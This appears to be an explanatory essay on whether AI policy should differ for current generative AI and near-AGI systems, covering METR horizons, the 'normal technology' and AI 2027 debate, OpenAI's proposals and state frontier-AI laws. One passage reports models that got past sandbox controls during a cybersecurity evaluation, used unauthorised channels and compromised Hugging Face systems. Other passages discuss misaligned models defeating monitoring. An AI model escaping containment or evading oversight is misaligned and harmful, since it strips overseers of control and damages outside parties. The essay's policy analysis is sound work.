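# Whether policy for current generative AI should differ from policy for systems approaching human-level AGI

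## What the question is, and where AI systems stand

AI policy consists of the laws, standards and government programmes that shape how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Wang and Barocas (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, drives most of the recent attention to AI policy. Some policymakers expect today's models to develop into machines that match people at most mental work, while others expect better versions of the products already on sale.

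Suppose a legislator has time for only one AI bill this session. One draft would require labels on deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos that pass for real ones. The other would make developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. If AI models will stay roughly as they are now, the labelling bill addresses a harm voters already face, while the testing bill seems to add paperwork for a hazard that may never arrive. If today's models are early versions of something far more capable, the testing bill sets up an inspection system while mistakes still do little harm, and labelling seems less important. The forecast does not settle the choice, because a person defrauded by a fake video needs help either way. But it does affect how much weight each bill should get, and the question is how large that effect should be.

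### The terms

Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio, video or code, together with the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Wang and Barocas distinguish generative models from predictive ones by how they learn. A predictive system, such as a credit scorer, learns one task from examples with known answers. A generative model learns by filling in missing pieces of its training data, such as masked words in a sentence, and in doing so builds an internal representation that is useful for tasks nobody had in mind. Some people see a path from these models to AGI because of this generality. It also makes the models hard to regulate, because the same model can screen job applicants and write children's stories. The most capable general-purpose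 models are called frontier models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in most fields. The path claim is that continued development of today's generative models will lead to AGI. Someone who rejects the path claim can still expect AGI by another route.

Other writers define AGI differently. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle tests for AI systems, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that AGI is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, a definition that Salvaggio (2025) cites in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. A trading agent might pass Suleyman's test and be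 useless at everything else, while a system might learn as quickly as a person and still fail it. A legislator therefore can't tell what "approaching AGI" means until the speaker names a test. Salvaggio also cites a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's adviser on AI. They began by describing AGI as a system "doing basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a description that Salvaggio points out would cover calculators.

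In *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. The choice of term matters in a statute because courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists had in mind. A law tied to the wrong term can also become less suited to its purpose as the technology changes. The review cites research finding that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to prefer ones based on human-like performance, a preference that may tilt lawmaking towards future threats.

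Rules also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule imposes a duty before harm occurs, as both of the legislator's drafts do. An ex post rule provides a remedy afterwards, as when someone sues a company whose chatbot defamed them. Ex post rules impose little burden while nothing goes wrong, and they let courts learn from real cases. But they work only if the victim can trace the harm and the defendant can pay for it. Ex ante rules don't depend on those conditions, but lawmakers must know in advance what to look for. A forecast of very large harms strengthens the case for acting early, but uncertainty about what form the harms will take makes early rules harder to write.

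### Whether, how soon and how dangerous

Arguments about AGI often conflate three questions: whether current models lead to it, how soon it would come, and how dangerous it would be. Someone can believe that current models lead to AGI but expect it to take thirty years, or expect it within a few years but think that ordinary institutions will cope. People who doubt that current models lead to AGI can still fear today's agents, some of which broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The questions look like one because the best-known camps, the writers who regard AI as a "normal technology" and the *AI 2027* forecasters, disagree on all three.

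Whether the path claim is true affects which systems a law should cover. Timing affects how long a legislature can wait for better evidence, and the degree of danger affects how burdensome a rule can reasonably be.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of more capable successors, connects the first two questions. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a stricter definition, in which the system designs its successor without human intervention. If current models can do even a good part of this work, they might quickly find what is still missing for AGI themselves. That possibility explains the interest in how much AI now contributes to AI research.

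### The evidence in late 2026

In early 2025, most AI researchers in one survey doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers, and according to Salvaggio, 76% thought success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". He also reports that 77% would prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over "the direct pursuit of AGI".

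Scaling usually means larger models with more data and computing power, whereas the path claim covers continued development of any kind, including new training methods. So a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still accept the path claim. The survey also predates every model discussed below.

Since then the measurement that people cite most often has been the task horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they take, then gives agents the same task. Let *p* be an agent's chance of success and *t* the time a human needs. METR fits a curve of the form

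log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

and reads off the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. This is the 50% horizon, and a stricter 80% horizon works the same way. Both describe the difficulty of the work in human hours; how long the agent itself runs is a separate matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts give a doubling time of about four months.

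In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. The human timings come from people new to the project, so an "eight-hour" task takes a new contractor eight hours and perhaps takes an employee who knows the code much less. Earlier and later doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,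 although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November with much longer tasks, some of which call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

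The path claim probably depends mainly on whether skill carries over from work that is easy to check to work that is not. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. It is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. The horizon curves are good evidence for the path claim if skill does carry over, but otherwise they show only that systems are becoming very capable at a specialised range of work.

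ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to general learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software setup that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies on equal terms. It scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike most real-world situations, have fixed rules and definite endings.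 Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that generative models only repeat patterns from their training data.

The most contested evidence concerns AI research itself. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published their conclusions on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used Claude mainly as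 an assistant.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the speed-up.

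People also disagree about whether Anthropic has doubled its pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the company as expecting to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its rate of progress, which implies that it hasn't yet. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration", according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

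OpenAI's figures, published on 18 November, are more modest. The company measured progress of 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, about 17% above Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam observes that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with the frontier, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their view conflicts less with METR's than it appears to, because laboratories also spend money on things other than training compute.

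Naam's larger complaint is that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, using data the companies released about their own staff's use of agents. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap may arise because insiders complete tasks faster than METR's contractors. By the highest estimate Naam mentions, they need only a tenth of the time, and adjusting for this would leave a factor of three or four. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. In the same release, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though the company cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. An agent that completes half of such tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest is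 a valuable assistant but a poor replacement for a person. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models.

Forecasters' reactions to METR's findings seem stronger than the numbers alone justify. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes both and notes that even among people who worry about such outcomes, most place them a few years away. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. OpenAI's target, set out in *Research acceleration*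 (2026), is an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. These predictions are about different things, and METR measured only how fast scores rise on well-specified tasks. Christiano's forecast also depends on whether the gains spread to judgment and whether people keep control of the resulting systems, and the November data do little to settle either question.

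## What each forecast of AI implies for policy

The fullest argument that AI policy must depend on a forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal because both transformed society gradually while people stayed in charge of them, and they expect the same of AI. They reject the rival view that AI may become a superintelligence that escapes human control, but they ask what a government should do while experts remain divided between the two views.

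### Containing AI or spreading it

If AI might soon become uncontrollable, a government would want very few organisations to have the most powerful systems, so that it could monitor them all. Narayanan and Kapoor call policies with this aim nonproliferation. Their examples are export controls on hardware and software, licence requirements for building or distributing powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

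Such policies leave fewer firms in the market and give more power to those that remain. That may be acceptable if the goal is to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, most of the harm will come from people using it for their own ends, whether they are terrorists, hostile states or, most commonly, businesses whose practices widen inequality. Concentration makes this harm worse and creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software that one flaw exposed them all. Products built on the same AI model would likewise share its flaws.

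Open models put AI in the hands of more firms, researchers and defenders, which helps against the harms of a normal technology. But nobody can recall a model after its release, so if one proved dangerously capable, governments would have no way to contain it. A government therefore can't decide well whether to allow open models without some view of which forecast is right.

The path claim creates this dilemma only if the systems arrive too fast, or prove too hard to control, for ordinary safeguards to work. Nonproliferation is not attractive otherwise. A new benchmark record alone is therefore not a reason to license developers.

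Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, an idea they take from Marchant and Stevens, who compared ways of governing emerging technologies. It means preparing in advance, both to make shocks less likely to cause harm and to limit the damage when they do. For example, the theft of a model's parameters is less dangerous if hospitals and power grids have already fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

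| Group | Examples | Does its value depend on the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | No-regret |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | No-regret |
| Protecting directly against AI harms | Early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incentives for defenders to use AI | No-regret |
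| Dispersing AI and its oversight | Competition, including open model releases; wide access to AI for defence; several regulators instead of one | Conflicts: useful if AI is normal, but might make a superintelligence harder to control |

No-regret policies still require money and political effort, and governments have been slow to adopt even these. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor blame paralysis in the US federal government and say that politicians find it easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on society as a whole. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may later feel forced to adopt harsher, less effective measures.

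For the fourth group, they advise proceeding cautiously and getting better at changing course. That works for some of its measures, such as trying several regulators, which a country can merge later. It works less well for open models, because a government that changes its mind can stop the next release but can't undo the last one. The advice is therefore safest if the danger appears in models that someone still controls.

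### Why a compromise is difficult

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two forecasts, which is how politicians usually settle such disagreements, is unlikely to work. Transparency needs no compromise because it helps under both. But when a measure helps under one forecast and hurts under the other, a weaker version may do the harm without providing the benefit. A licensing scheme loose enough to keep the market competitive would leave many organisations able to build a dangerous system, while one strict enough to stop them would concentrate the market.

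In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also doubt that people can hold a position midway between the two outlooks, which they describe as rival accounts of how technology affects society that can't be mixed without contradiction. But the essay also separates their economic case, which rests on slow adoption, from their safety case, and allows that a reader could consistently accept just one.

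The journalist Derek Thompson has done so in an essay on his own site. He praises their account of the economy, then asks what follows if it is wrong. He thinks AI may affect jobs as a normal technology would but still pose abnormal safety risks, because new models show dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee. In his view, this justifies "extraordinary" rules, including limits on what companies may sell.

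In their newsletter reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection from misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. The risk of misuse depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether governments invest in defence. They expect tools that find software flaws automatically to favour defenders, who can fix the flaws first. Their case against restricting AI would be much weaker in any field where attackers benefit more, however slowly the economy changes.

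Kapoor and Narayanan also explain what makes an intervention extraordinary. It restricts activity to prevent harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a bill that makes developers test their most capable models before release is only partly extraordinary. It is precautionary, and it burdens developers because criminals might misuse their products, but a legislature would debate and pass it in the usual way.

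The two authors do accept some restrictions. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, though a poor way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. They also say that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. A short delay for evaluation restricts access to improve resilience, and governments can adopt it without deciding whether superintelligence is coming. It is probably the best available answer to the claim that no compromise can work, although it helps only if defenders use the time.

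Much of AI law lies outside this dispute. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor object only to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They do not object to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or job losses.

### The case for treating AI as abnormal

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disagrees with their forecast. The group thinks AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overturn any current judgment about what AI can't do.

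Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to adapt, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without hospital approval. These findings can both be right, because the share of working hours measures how much people use AI, while the share of doctors measures how many use it at all.

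The group's better argument is that its scenario needs very few adopters, namely AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research the day the model works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2025 guide that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real-world use. Their disagreement is therefore about how much an AI system can gain without cooperation from the outside world. If it can gain a great deal, rules that apply only when a product reaches customers come too late.

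The two sides also disagree about safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on monitoring, audits and defences outside the model, much as email filters stop fraud without anyone redesigning email. The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for systems near human ability, but doubts they would hold against anything much more capable. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are working for the enemy. Giving defenders better AI doesn't help if that AI is working against them. This is a serious objection to relying on resilience alone, but it applies only to systems that are both highly capable and misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' or users' intentions.

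The group denies that its policies would concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It calls banning open models while leaving corporate AI alone a straw man, and says that most proposed safety laws contain exemptions for open-source projects. It expects large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and wants rules aimed at them. Rules that slow the leading companies, or treaties under which countries slow down together, would limit the leaders' power as well as the risk of losing control of AI.

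This reply is convincing for rules that restrict the leading companies, since a cap on the largest training projects might well narrow a leading company's advantage. It is less convincing for measures that limit who may enter the field. The group itself mentions agreements to keep chips from rogue states, and such agreements work by limiting the number of actors. So whether containing AI conflicts with dispersing power depends on how a government designs the restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the conflict as more general than it is.

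The AI Futures Project also questions whether dispersal makes a society more resilient. A government trying to cut off funds to terrorists after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Many independent systems are less likely to fail together, but a government can act faster when there are few of them, so these two kinds of resilience can conflict.

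The group also argues that societies should prepare for a danger even if it is distant. Even if transformative AI is 50 years away, people alive today or their children will face it, and societies regularly regret delaying action on problems such as antibiotic resistance. This argument supports inexpensive preparation on almost any timeline. It is a weaker argument for costly restrictions now, because waiting would provide better evidence about which restrictions work.

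A person can share the group's concern about rapid progress and still reject nonproliferation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that fast progress could make catastrophic misuse possible, but she prefers resilience because she thinks a strict regime to prevent access would fail and would damage freedom. *AI is not normal technology*, a more hawkish post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, since slowing down would weaken the West's defences while its adversaries sped up. To support nonproliferation, both writers would have to change their views on enforcement or geopolitics, not just their forecasts of AI.

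### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, organised it. He and some of the others had attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

The central term in the statement is strong AGI, which its signatories define more strictly than AGI in the sense used so far. A strong AGI learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything humans can do, faster and at lower cost. Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology before that point, and that it will no longer be a normal technology if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

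So the two camps disagree much more about the forecast than about what would follow from it, though some disagreement about the consequences remains. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't emerge in a laboratory, because it would have to learn through long experience in the world, and they leave open whether their framework would still apply if it arrived that gradually. The *AI 2027* authors add in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. People who agree that a situation would be abnormal may still want different laws for it, and the signatories did not say that strong AGI would justify licences.

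The policies they share cover a good deal of ground:

- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for thinking their systems safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and again at the end of it.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and create legal safe harbours for outside researchers.
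- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, while everyone treats each system as possibly misaligned.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models, and should help useful AI spread through the economy.
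- Governments should look out for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret.

Most of this matches the second and third groups in the table. The audits during training go further than one might expect from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. The list omits licences, export controls and open-weight models, where the two forecasts imply conflicting policies. The two camps have agreed on the policies that were easiest to agree on, though these aren't trivial. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if governments can't manage these policies, they have little hope of enacting anything more radical.

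Some of the shared list may be politically feasible in the United States. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, argued in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong standalone AI law would still face a presidential veto. But he saw signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, and probable bipartisan support for tighter export controls on China. Export controls are a form of nonproliferation, and they attract votes partly because of national rivalry, which has little to do with the path claim.

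People preparing for faster change have their own list of cautious measures, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It predicts that AI will automate more of AI research and recommends that the United States be able to slow that work if necessary, though it leaves open whether slowing it would do more good than harm. It proposes rules only for development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This prepares for stricter rules without committing to them, which differs from choosing only rules that suit both forecasts.

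### How the shared predictions have fared

The joint statement also predicts that AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's scores on that test in September 2026 suggest that the prediction is at least on schedule.

So far, the economy has also looked much as they expected. They predicted that industries would hand tasks over to AI gradually and that people would move to other work. Thompson observed in 2026 that employment and wages were still rising, even in occupations that had seemed exposed to automation, such as radiology. But current employment figures aren't evidence for one camp over the other, since both expected normal conditions at this stage.

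Their prediction about autonomy has done worse. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the logs. They still concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help on certain kinds of task.

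Two months later, agents caused harm outside the company that was testing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past the controls separating them from the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was an unreleased research model. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of technological alarmism see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

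The incident provides little evidence about whether superintelligence is near, but it counts against a central claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while companies develop it. A model that no customer could use harmed an outside company. Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented the damage, which is consistent with the resilience argument, but rules that begin at public release would not have applied.

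The signatories expected that automating parts of research would speed up progress "but not dramatically so", because people would still limit the pace of the rest. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic puts that prediction in doubt, if the finding holds up. In the other direction, Narayanan and Kapoor's essays for August 2026 include *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is based on two case studies. These findings are compatible, because an agent may greatly speed up the well-defined parts of research and still fail at the rest.

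All the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and none would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by then. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the earliest date, and he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, so the agreement on timing may have lasted only about a year. The agreement on policy doesn't depend on timing, since both camps chose those measures to suit either future.

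### OpenAI in 2023 and 2026

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted no licences or audits for systems below a "significant" threshold, and considered the risks of the systems then in use comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also warned that applying similar standards to ordinary systems would dilute the attention that superintelligence needed.

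On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open*. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said the rules should cover only the "handful" of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and should not be used to regulate open-weight models. He also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed. He said OpenAI had not supported some of them earlier but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

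Both proposals have two tiers, with strict rules for the most powerful systems and few for everyone else. OpenAI has, however, lowered the threshold for strict rules. In 2023 it placed the models of the time in the lower tier and reserved its strictest proposals for systems more powerful than any technology yet created. By 2026 it wanted mandatory rules for the best existing models, and Lehane wanted binding rules even though he said fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening. The lower threshold is consistent with a forecast that superintelligence will arrive sooner. If it might follow quickly from models like today's, it makes sense to have inspectors and standards in place beforehand.

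The California bills show how loosely a forecast can be connected to the measures it leads someone to support. Two concern the independent organisations and auditors that would check AI systems. Another protects children who use companion chatbots, and its value doesn't depend on AGI. The fourth requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kind of defence, because restricting access to dangerous materials works whether or not a terrorist has used AI. As OpenAI has moved towards regulation, it has come to support some of the policies its critics already favoured.

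Both statements can easily be read as serving OpenAI's commercial interests. The 2023 proposal exempted everything OpenAI was then selling and put the burden on systems that did not yet exist. The 2026 proposal would bind OpenAI's closest competitors as well as OpenAI, and Lehane himself says that safeguards will help persuade people to adopt the technology. He announced his support for the California bills after they had passed, when it could influence only the governor's decision. An article from GZERO Media suggests another motive for the industry's warnings in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Talk of enormously powerful products would help them do that, and a slower pace would help them cope with shortages of money and data centres.

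These motives are plausible, but a reader could find a commercial reason for OpenAI to oppose rules, to ask for rules on distant systems or to ask for rules on its current ones, so they don't explain why it chose one position over another. A company's interest in a claim also doesn't make the claim false. Lehane's proposal exempts small developers until they approach the frontier, so it doesn't fit well with the usual suspicion that large firms want regulation because it burdens small ones. It would still affect a newcomer trying to join the leaders.

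*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, concludes that such warnings should inform policy but not determine it. For a legislator, that means giving little weight to a company's forecast unless outsiders can check it, and judging each proposed rule as if someone other than the company had proposed it. Commercial interest is likely to have the most influence on the details of the rules. OpenAI, for example, is developing a framework for reporting serious misalignment that it hopes will inform federal law, so the company may help decide which of its own failures it has to report.

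## How laws decide which AI systems get stricter rules

OpenAI's proposals of 2023 and 2026 both reserve the strictest rules for the most powerful systems, as do laws passed by the European Union and three American states. A legislature can decide which systems get these rules based on how much computation was used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company that built it, or a definition of AGI or superintelligence. Some of these tests can be applied before a project starts, others only once the system exists.

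### Training compute

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, needs about 3.8 × 10^25.

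The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the American state laws set the threshold at 10^26. The smaller model falls below both thresholds. The larger one is in the stricter tier in Europe but not in the United States, where it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to qualify. Developers calculate the total themselves, and can do so before training begins because they choose the model's size and the amount of training data. A company therefore knows its duties before paying for training, and the rule can be applied without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

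The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

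The Biden administration introduced the US threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado finds no strong technical reason for that number. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection holds, the threshold will cover a large part of the industry.

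### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws classify developers by training compute and revenue. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, set the pattern. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the other two as built on the same template.

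Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model parameters from theft and manage the dangers of internal use. They must summarise their risk assessments with each release and, every three months by default, send officials a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

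| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Framework duty starts 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement that large developers must file in order to operate | No | Every two years | Every year from 2027 |
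| Official recommendations for updating the law | Yearly from 2027, on the definitions | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The laws exclude most of the businesses that use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers in New York. The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) also exempts universities doing academic research. For large developers, it sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies that can afford to train frontier models.

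None of the three laws uses AGI to decide who is covered. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the definition covers weapons as well as models that act on their own, legislators can support it even if they don't think current models lead to AGI.

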